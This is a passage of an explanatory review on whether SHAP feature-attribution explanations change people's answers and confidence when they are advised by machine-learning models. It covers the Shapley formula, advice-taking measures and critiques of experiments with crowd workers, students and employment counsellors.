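# Does a SHAP explanation change people's answers and confidence? The experimental evidence

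## How SHAP explains a prediction and how a change of mind is measured

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, or features, and giving each feature a positive or negative number. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it is now a standard choice for models that work on tables of data, such as those that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. The final decision in such work usually belongs to a person, who sees the model's prediction, perhaps with a chart of SHAP values, and may well have already formed a view of the case.

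Does the chart make people more willing to give up their initial view, and does it leave them more or less sure of their answer? Experimenters have used different kinds of explanation, measures and procedures to study this, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Interpreting them requires understanding what a SHAP explanation contains and what counts as a change of mind.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

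SHAP is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives the amount by which each input pushed a prediction up or down. Other kinds include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around the case being explained, and heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Attribution methods can rank the features of the same prediction quite differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A finding about people who saw one kind of attribution therefore may not hold for people who saw another. Written rationales differ from SHAP even more, since they may not assign an amount to any input.

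The rule behind SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players had won together. In SHAP the players are the features. What they share is the gap between the model's prediction for this case and a baseline, the output one would expect from the model if it knew none of the case's features. The formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

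$\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when $i$ joins the group. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1.

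The fraction is a weight. It is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed to the model one at a time. There are $|F|!$ possible orders. The features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways, so the product of these two numbers is the number of orders that qualify. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders.

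Suppose a model scores loan applicants for risk from 0 to 100 using two features, debts and missed payments. The score is 30 with neither feature, which is the baseline, 50 with debts alone, 40 with missed payments alone, and 70 with both. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Debts add 20 points when they come first (from 30 to 50) and 30 when they come second (from 40 to 70), so their SHAP value is 25. Missed payments add 10 points when they come first and 20 when they come second, so their SHAP value is 15. The two values add up to 40, the difference between the baseline of 30 and the final score of 70.

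Alone, A adds 20 points and B adds 10. The other 10 of the 40 points arise only when both features are present, and the formula splits them evenly. A loan officer who sees "25" beside the applicant's debts cannot tell from that number that 5 of the points depend on the missed payments.

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula by proving that it is the only formula for additive explanations that meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes to depend on it at least as much as before. The proof does not determine how $v(S)$ should be defined. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose what replaces it, and different choices have produced competing definitions of Shapley values. The number of feature groups doubles with each additional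 feature, reaching 32,768 with 15 features, so software generally approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula simplifies to the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value in this case and its average value. If the value is exactly average, the feature's SHAP value is zero, however much the model relies on that feature in general. Because SHAP values describe one prediction, a short bar doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature in other cases.

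### The waterfall plot, and what it leaves open

A waterfall plot shows the sum as a series of bars. For the loan applicant, it starts at the bottom, at 30. A bar for B runs from 30 to 45, and above it a bar for A runs from 45 to 70, the model's score. Both bars are red because both features raise the score. A feature that lowered the score would have a blue bar running the other way. By default, the plot has at most ten rows, and the software merges the least influential features into one row if there are more than ten features, according to the *waterfall plot* page in SHAP's documentation.

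When the model is a classifier, meaning that it predicts which class a case belongs to, bars of equal length can represent different changes in probability. The documentation's example predicts whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year in the 1990s, and its axis is in log-odds, the default for classifiers of that type. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A log-odds value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%, so a bar of length 1 adds 23 percentage points if it starts at 0 but only 15 if it starts at 1. Whether people read the bars correctly is a separate empirical question.

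Someone can read the plot perfectly and still not know whether the prediction is right. The name of Lundberg and Lee's first condition, "local accuracy", is likely to mislead, because it means that the explanation matches the model's output for this case and implies nothing about whether the output matches the facts. If the applicant goes on to repay the loan without trouble, the prediction of 70 was much too high, but the bars are still 15 and 25, and they still add up. If a model is trained on mislabelled records, SHAP will divide its bad predictions just as exactly as it divides good ones.

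In an example from the SHAP documentation, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the predicted probability that the person had a high income, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. The plot shows this effect but not the reason for it, and according to the documentation, finding the reason would take a closer look at the data. The bars also do not show causation. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A bar of 25 for the applicant's debts is therefore not evidence that paying off the debts would make the applicant a safer borrower.

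A SHAP explanation could still help someone catch a mistake, but only if they already know something relevant. A loan officer who has learned that the missed payments were a bank's clerical error can see that 15 points rest on them, and can discount the score accordingly. An officer who doesn't know this sees an orderly chart whether the score is right or wrong, and may find it convincing. Both officers might change their answers after looking at the plot, so a count of changed answers will not show which of them caught an error.

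### Measuring a change of mind

Most of the relevant measures come from a procedure psychologists call the judge–advisor system. A person answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The initial judgement is the answer the person records before seeing the AI's prediction.

When people choose between fixed options, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's estimates of their own competence affect their use of AI advice, uses this formula. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the measure more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If a person initially disagrees with the AI in 40 of 100 decisions and switches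 in 16 of them, the switch rate is 40%, but only 16% of all decisions changed. Final agreement with the AI is 76%, because the person had already given the same answer in the other 60 cases. The 76% figure assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, which *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found in only 0.68% of cases.

Numerical answers allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

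$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{initial judgement}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial judgement}}$$

If a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk at 40, sees the model's estimate of 70 and settles on 55, the officer has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.5. An officer who stays at 40 has a weight of 0, and one who moves to 70 has a weight of 1.

The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial judgement, because the denominator is then zero. Someone who already agrees with the advice cannot move closer to it, so the final answer cannot show how much the advice counted. These trials have to be excluded, even though the advice may have had an effect, for instance on confidence. When the advice and the initial judgement are very close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, an initial judgement of 69, advice of 70 and a final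 answer of 72 give a weight of 3. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows a common practice and sets all weights above 1 to 1, noting that such overshooting makes up about 6% of cases in the literature. It also takes absolute values of both differences, so the weight does not distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. An officer who sees advice of 70 and moves from 40 to 30 gets a weight of 0.33, the same as one who moves from 40 to 50.

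A mean weight of advice can also hide how a person responds from trial to trial. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, repeat a warning from earlier research that a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it outright on 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. A histogram would show this pattern. To find typical values, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. These figures are not about explanations, but the size of the difference that went with the adviser's description matters for experiments on them. An experimenter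 who describes the AI more favourably to the group that sees SHAP plots may find an effect that has nothing to do with the plots.

Confidence needs its own measure because it can change while the answer stays the same. A confidence shift is the change in a person's stated confidence between two points in the same decision, such as from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale. It should be interpreted alongside the answers, because someone who switches to the opposite answer and is just as confident as before has a confidence shift of zero.

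### Three experimental designs

The simplest design shows the AI's prediction at once, together with the case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short verbal reasons drawn from those values. A control condition had no explanations. This design can show whether explanations alter accuracy, speed or stated confidence, but it cannot show a change of mind, because an analyst who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer without it.

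Asking for an initial judgement records what a person would answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. The person then sees the prediction, with or without an explanation, and decides again. Researchers can calculate switch rates and weights of advice from the two answers, but these measure the effect of everything shown in between. Suppose that 45% of people switch after seeing a prediction with a waterfall plot. Some people would switch after seeing the prediction alone, so isolating the plot's effect requires a prediction-only condition, a comparison group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. If 40% switch in that condition, the plot raised the switch rate by 5 percentage points, whereas if 50% do, the plot made people less willing to switch.

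Recording an initial judgement can affect how people respond to advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes a tendency to anchor on one's first estimate, which cuts short deliberation on the advice. Spillner and colleagues worry that their own procedure, which prompts people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, might reduce acceptance of both good and bad advice. A switch rate from such an experiment may therefore not carry over to a workplace where the prediction is on the screen from the start. The difference between the explanation group and the prediction-only group is more reliable, since both groups recorded an initial judgement in the same way, but it could still be smaller or larger among people who had not recorded one.

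Another design shows participants the prediction and the explanation in separate steps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Participants could revise their answer and confidence at each step. The explanations were heat maps or rationales written by a language model, not SHAP values. This design compares each person's responses with their own earlier ones, and only the explanation is added between the second answer and the third.

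Changes at the third step follow the explanation but were not necessarily caused by it, because that step also gives participants more time and another invitation to reconsider. Separating these influences would require a group that sees only the same prediction again at the third step. Cohen and colleagues ran further experiments with prediction-only groups, but those participants answered each question once, so the results can't separate the influences either. The explanation also has limited room to increase agreement with the AI. If people adopted the AI's answer at the second step, the explanation can at most send them back to their original answer. New switches to the AI's answer can come only from people who had already resisted the prediction alone, and they may well be the hardest to persuade. A small effect at the third step is therefore weak evidence about what the same explanation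 would do if it were shown together with the prediction.

### When switching helps

Suppose that an experiment does establish that SHAP plots raise the switch rate. Is that good news? It depends on which predictions people switched to. In a task with two options, one side of every disagreement is right, and this leaves four possibilities:

| Initial judgement | AI's prediction | Final answer | Outcome |
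|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified refusal |

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Published figures for over-reliance can include cases that the table does not. Under the older counting method that Raees and Papangelis describe, over-reliance also includes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, even though the person did not change their answer.

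An example shows why the split matters. Suppose people disagree with the AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. In the prediction-only condition, people switch to the AI's answer half the time, whether or not it is right. They get 30 answers correct by switching and 20 by refusing, for a total of 50. If adding a plot raises switching to 70%, again whether or not the AI is right, they get 42 correct by switching and 12 by refusing, for a total of 54. Accuracy improves because people defer more often to an AI that is right in most of the disagreements, but they are no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same plot would lower the number of correct answers from 50 to 46.

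*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance (2024)* found that people corrected their own mistakes by switching to the AI's right answer more often when explanations included examples than when they gave only feature information. But people who saw examples were also worse than people who saw no explanation at keeping a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong. An overall switch rate would have shown only that examples were persuasive.

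Researchers often report such results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change. If 40% of people switch, the odds of switching are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 1.33, which is a probability of 57%, not 80%. The gap widens as the odds ratio grows. Spillner and colleagues write that people who saw a bar chart of feature importance were "4.9x as likely" to switch as people who saw no explanation, but the 4.9 is an odds ratio. For someone with a 40% chance of switching, it would mean a chance of about 77%, slightly less than double. Multiplying 40% by 4.9 would give 196%, which is impossible.

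Ratios below 1 work the same way. In an exploratory analysis, Cohen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.58 for each additional point of initial confidence, which they correctly describe as 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. One additional point would lower a 50% probability to about 37%. Two additional points would lower it to about 25%, because each point multiplies the odds by 0.58.

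*When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, an experiment with written explanations rather than SHAP, shows why these distinctions matter. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.16, which would take a person who is right 60% of the time to about 63.5%. The evidence is thin, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.33 and the reported p-value of .025 is one-sided. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested whether the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI depended on whether its answer was right or wrong. They found no reliable difference, and they caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

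## Early experiments on revising a prediction

In three experiments published in 2019 and 2020, people made predictions from short tables of facts, and researchers tested the effect of adding a model's output and an explanation of it. Two experiments used SHAP values and the third used LIME. The models were simple by present standards, but later papers still cite the results, sometimes with more certainty than the samples justify.

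### How a confidence score changed switching

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) studied whether people can learn to follow a model when it is likely to be right and ignore it when it is likely to be wrong, which the paper calls trust calibration. The 72 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read eight facts about a person in the 1994 census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants also saw, beside each fact, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned that much, which gave novices some of the knowledge an expert would have.

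After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants completed 40 more. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw information about the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. Independently of this, half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it. Half also knew they were working with a model that ignored marital status, while the other half worked with a model that did not. Combining the three factors gave eight conditions with nine people in each.

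Most of a model's predictions on such data are fairly confident, so a random sample would have contained few uncertain ones. The researchers therefore gave each participant eight cases from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. On these cases, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants on their own were right 65% of the time.

People who saw the model's confidence score chose its answer more often overall (p = .035), because they switched to it clearly more often when the score was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, seeing the score made little difference, though below 60% those who saw it seemed to switch slightly less. People who did not see the score switched at about the same rate in every confidence band, so they were not distinguishing the model's strong predictions from its weak ones on their own. The pattern was similar whether or not participants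 saw the prediction, although for those who did not, the "switch rate" was the share of all cases they handed over to the model.

The score did not make final answers more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the combined accuracy of people and model in this experiment as 73%, slightly below the 75% that participants would have reached by accepting every prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the model in every band, so when they rejected a doubtful prediction, their own answer was usually no better. In the high bands, where the score did change behaviour, people and model seldom disagreed.

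Other research on confidence scores is less consistent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review, reports that people adopt high-confidence advice more readily than low-confidence advice. But in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, compared with no score, a low score reduced participants' reported trust (p = .023), while a high score did not reliably increase it (p = .169). That is nearly the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, though reported trust and switching are different measures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching in a question-answering task.

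### Adding SHAP values

For their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine new people to do the same income task with a bar chart in place of the confidence score. The paper calls the bars a "local explanation", meaning an explanation of a single prediction. It calls the technique the "Shapley method" and cites Lundberg and Lee, so the bars were SHAP values. Orange bars showed what pushed the prediction towards high income, blue bars showed what pushed it towards low income, and a pale blue bar showed the baseline.

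The researchers compared these nine people with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen its confidence score. The switch rate with SHAP bars did not differ reliably from the prediction-only rate (p = .66), and it did not rise with the model's confidence. The group that saw the score switched more often than either of the other groups. Final accuracy was lower with the bars, but it did not differ reliably among the three groups.

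Nine people per group is far too few for this null result to mean much. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.4 standard deviations. If individual switch rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the bars would have had to change the average by about 28 points. With that same spread, even two groups with identical averages would have given a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −20 to +20 points. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people per group. The researchers also recruited the group that saw the bars separately, rather than assigning people to groups at random.

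The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) nevertheless summarises it as showing that local explanations have no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

A year earlier, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had reported a larger test of SHAP. It studied the task of checking cases that a model has flagged, as a fraud analyst checks a suspicious payment, but used the same census data, cut down to five features, instead of real alerts. The participants were 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course. Each student saw ten people whom the model had flagged as high earners and decided whether each flag was correct. For each case, the students first saw the person's details, the model's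 confidence score and its average score, then saw the case again with SHAP values added and could change their answer.

Accuracy was 59% before the SHAP values appeared and 61% afterwards, across 978 pairs of answers (p = .346). The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than their chosen threshold of 5 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference among nine people. It is still somewhat weaker than evidence from 978 independent pairs would be, because each student gave about ten answers and all the students judged the same ten cases, but the test treats the answers as independent.

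Students changed more answers than the small change in accuracy suggests. The published test statistics imply that they changed about 136 of the 978 answers, or 14%. Roughly 74 went from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong, a net gain of 12. Some changes may have been towards the model's prediction and others away from it, but the published totals do not separate the two, so they cannot be used to calculate a switch rate. As in Cohen and colleagues' three-step experiment, no group took a second look without the explanation, so it is also unclear how many of the changes were due to SHAP.

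The paper uses "confidence" to mean the model's score. The researchers did not ask students how sure they were, so the experiment cannot show whether their confidence changed. They did ask about mental effort, on a separate set of cases, and the averages on a nine-point scale were almost identical, at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it.

Afterwards the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how they had reached their decisions. They mentioned the person's details most often, followed by the model's confidence score. Students took SHAP values that looked sensible as evidence that the prediction was right, and typically adjusted the score in their heads when the values looked odd. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the predicted probability of a high income, found this "quite counter-intuitive", and argued that the score was probably too low. Groups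 rarely described SHAP values changing their initial belief. These reports are recollections and may not match what the students did at the time.

In a second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results from 13 features. They saw all the information at once, so they had no initial judgement to revise. The estimated effect of SHAP on accuracy was an odds ratio of about 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.61. That range includes both a halving and a more than doubling of the odds of a correct answer, so it is unclear from this experiment whether SHAP improved or reduced accuracy.

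The participants' written reasons are more informative. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large SHAP value for it. The researchers found shifts of this kind in five of fourteen cases. SHAP could evidently draw people's attention to a fact they would otherwise have overlooked, but the experiment could not establish whether this helped them.

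### Explained advice and the size of revisions

The clearest sign that an explanation can make people revise their predictions further comes from a task with numerical answers. In *Are you sure?* (2020), Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk to predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students on a scale from 0 to 20. Participants read 14 facts about a student, such as weekly study time and past failures, and made a prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Each person did this for five students and earned more money for better predictions.

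The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of support:

- A linear regression, a model that adds up weighted features, with colours marking which features raised or lowered grades.
- A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with no explanation.
- The same random forest with a LIME explanation of the prediction for that student.
- The same random forest with LIME explanations for three representative students, meant to give a general idea of how the model worked.

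Nobody in this experiment saw SHAP values. The second group is the prediction-only condition for the third and fourth.

| Support | Average error before advice | Average error after advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| Random forest alone | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, explained for this student | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, explained through three examples | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

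At these average weights, someone who predicted a grade of 8 and then saw advice of 14 would move to about 10.5 without an explanation and about 11.4 with an explanation for that student. Burkart and colleagues report that people used the unexplained forest's advice significantly less than any of the other three kinds. Because those three include the linear regression, this contradicts what the abstract calls the major finding, that people did not rely on interpretable models more than on black boxes. The weights of 0.56 for explanations for the individual student and 0.55 for the three examples also do not support the paper's conclusion that people used the individual explanations more.

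The evidence that explanations increased the weight of advice is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Weight of advice differed by 0.365 standard deviations between the forest with no explanation and the forest with an explanation for the individual student. With 100 independent predictions in each group, that gives a p-value of about .01. But each group's 100 predictions came from only 20 people, and someone who gives the first piece of advice little weight will probably do the same with the next four. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 predictions would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the p-value would be about .09. The difference may well be real, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

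The instructions could also have produced some of the difference. Everyone who worked with the random forest read that such models are sometimes treated as black boxes and that nobody can say with certainty how they reach a prediction. The two explanation groups also read that an additional, interpretable model could help, but the prediction-only group did not. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis showed that the way an adviser is described can be associated with a difference of 16 percentage points in how far people move, slightly more than the gap here. The four groups rated the support as about equally useful, with averages between 5.35 and 5.55 on a seven-point scale.

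The larger revisions brought people closer to the true grades, but that does not mean participants had learned when to trust the model. The random forest's average error was 2.90, less than half the participants' initial error, so almost any movement towards its advice was likely to help. Participants gave the most weight to the linear regression's advice, even though its average error was higher, at 4.64, and those who used it ended up with the largest errors of the four groups.

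### Reading reliability from an attribution

Someone deciding whether to switch needs to know how likely the prediction is to be right. A confidence score estimates this directly, but a reader of SHAP values must add them to the baseline to get the same estimate.

Take an invented model that predicts high income for two people, with its SHAP values in log-odds:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
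| Baseline | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Marital status | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Occupation | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Age | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Hours per week | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of high income | 90% | 60% |

A confidence score would immediately distinguish the two cases, because it would be nine out of ten for A and six out of ten for B. To see this difference from the bars, a person has to add them up and know that a total close to zero means an uncertain prediction. It is easier to check whether the longest bar makes sense, but that bar is marital status in both cases and seems equally sensible in each.

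Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment. They show two low-confidence predictions in which marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, and point out that the same plausible reason would often appear when confidence was high. This would explain why the switch rate stayed flat among people who saw the bars, but it is speculation, because the researchers never asked participants to estimate the model's confidence from the bars. They also allow that some people may have felt overloaded or ignored the chart. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) later listed awareness of the model's uncertainty as one of three requirements for a good explanation, alongside understanding and trust calibration.

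The chart's design could matter too. Participants had to add up the bars themselves, whereas a waterfall plot ends at the model's output. Even then, if the plot were in log-odds, readers would have to know that 0.4 means a probability of about 60%.

In the experiment by Weerts and colleagues, students had the model's confidence score both before and after the SHAP values appeared, so they would have learned nothing new about its confidence by adding up the bars. SHAP added only the reasons for the prediction, which help only students who can recognise a bad reason, as the group that objected to the capital gain did. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy hardly changed, and the result does not show how students would have used SHAP values without a score. The students' reliance on the score was also justified only if the score was accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's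 probabilities matched how often it was right, but Weerts and colleagues warn that raw scores often do not.

If people in Burkart and colleagues' experiment really gave more weight to explained advice, the difference between scores and attributions cannot explain why. LIME explanations do not show how likely a prediction is to be right, and may simply have made the advice more persuasive. Spillner and colleagues' later finding of more switching with bar charts and text also concerns how often people adopt advice.

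Bansal and colleagues tested this with far more people, 1,626 across three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews and of book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that always accepting its answer would give participants little advantage. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions, not SHAP values. Adding explanations to the AI's prediction and confidence made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. People's accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little.

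None of the three early experiments measured people's confidence in their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did, in an experiment with about 200 people that used explanations other than SHAP. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Without an explanation, for example, their confidence averaged 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Seeing an explanation made no reliable difference to their confidence (p = .652).

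## Employment counsellors, investors and estate agents with beliefs of their own

Employment counsellors deal with jobseekers every day and may well disagree with a model about what keeps someone out of work, whereas the students who judged census records had little reason to hold firm views about what makes a person's income high. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) tested whether counsellors become more confident when SHAP lists features they rely on themselves. The researchers expected confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence to fit one's existing beliefs.

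### Counsellors and the six features

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment agency in a European country. Whenever someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor had to rate the person's risk of being involuntarily out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. The researchers trained a model to make the same assessment from 95 features, 89 about the person and 6 about the job centre. Counsellors at three randomly chosen job centres saw the model's assessment with a SHAP explanation, while those at three other centres saw only the assessment. The six centres handled 44,882 registrations during the trial, but the paper does not give the number of counsellors.

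Each explanation named six features. For a high-risk assessment, they were the six that had raised the risk most, and for a low-risk assessment, the six that had lowered it most. For a medium-risk assessment, they were three of each.

Counsellors saw all this before they recorded a judgement. They then kept the model's assessment or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Because they recorded no initial judgement and rated their confidence only once per case, neither a switch rate nor a confidence shift can be calculated. The evidence about SHAP therefore comes entirely from comparing the centres.

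The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final assessments rather than asking about them directly. They used a regression that predicted each assessment from the person's features, and dropped the weaker predictors until seven remained. The person's receipt of a social integration subsidy was the strongest predictor of a "high" assessment. The other six were age, two age bands, a contract that had ended, earlier long-term unemployment and earlier suspensions of a subsidy.

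For each case, the researchers counted how many of these seven features were among the six with the most influential SHAP values. They could make the same count for the centres where counsellors did not see the list. Next, they took the average confidence in cases with at least four matching features and subtracted the average confidence in cases with none. They did this separately for centres with and without SHAP and subtracted one result from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

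$$D=\bigl(\bar C^{\text{SHAP}}_{4+}-\bar C^{\text{SHAP}}_{0}\bigr)-\bigl(\bar C^{\text{none}}_{4+}-\bar C^{\text{none}}_{0}\bigr)$$

$\bar C$ is average confidence, the superscript says whether counsellors saw SHAP, and the subscript gives the number of matching features.

The second bracket is needed because cases with many matches may differ from other cases for reasons unrelated to SHAP. An older person on a subsidy, for example, may simply be harder to assess. The gap at the centres without SHAP measures such differences, so subtracting it should leave the effect of seeing the list. This works only if both sets of centres would have had the same gap without SHAP.

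The published regression gives these averages:

| Matching features | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.284 points (standard error 0.040, 95% confidence interval about 0.21 to 0.36). Wan and colleagues describe this as an increase in relative confidence when the explanation matches what counsellors believe. But most of it comes from the cases without a match, where counsellors who saw SHAP were less confident than those who did not. Where four or more features matched, SHAP barely changed their confidence.

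Cases without any match also seem to have been rare. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, and the published ones imply that only about 4% of cases with two or fewer matches at the centres without SHAP had no match at all. When the researchers compared cases with four or more matches to those with two or fewer, the difference-in-differences fell to 0.028 (standard error 0.017). The large estimate therefore applies to an unusual situation, and the effect in ordinary cases was close to zero.

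The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The researchers assigned whole job centres to SHAP, but their randomisation test, which gave p-values below .01 for the main result, reshuffles individual ratings. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled centres could not produce a p-value below .05, however large the effect. Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centres are an unlikely explanation, because the estimate grows with the difference in overlap. But a similar pattern could arise if staff at some centres were less sure than others about, say, older clients.

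The measure of belief is also indirect. The researchers acknowledge that the seven features may partly reflect what the model relied on, because counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's. Three of the seven concern age, so four matches may amount to two separate ideas. The count ignores direction, so a feature that counsellors think lowers the risk still counts as a match if SHAP lists it as raising the risk.

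The direction of the counsellors' changes matters most in another version of the test, which used features associated with overruling the model. When counsellors raised the model's risk rating, the difference-in-differences between cases with at least two such features on the list and cases with none was 0.268 (standard error 0.049). Here SHAP did increase confidence where features matched, by about 0.18 points. When counsellors lowered the rating, the estimate was 0.103 (standard error 0.059), and the 95% interval just includes zero.

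It is doubtful whether a match in this version means agreement. One feature that went with raising the rating was receiving no social integration subsidy. Suppose the model rates someone as low risk partly for that reason, but the counsellor finds the missing subsidy less reassuring than the model's rating implies. Seeing it on the list would show the counsellor where they disagree with the model, and could make them surer about overruling it, even though the explanation hadn't confirmed their own view.

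Wan and colleagues do not report whether SHAP changed how often counsellors overruled the model. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trial and reports that explanations had a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The rise in confidence fits the regression, in which SHAP added 0.01 points for cases with two or fewer matches and 0.03 for cases with four or more. SHAP may still have changed counsellors' decisions if the good and bad changes cancelled out, as they nearly did among Weerts and colleagues' students.

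Wan and colleagues worry that uneven confidence could still do harm. A counsellor who rates two people as equally high-risk but is surer about one of them might give that person the only training place. This example is hypothetical, since the trial did not measure how counsellors allocated help.

### Investors who counted one trait twice

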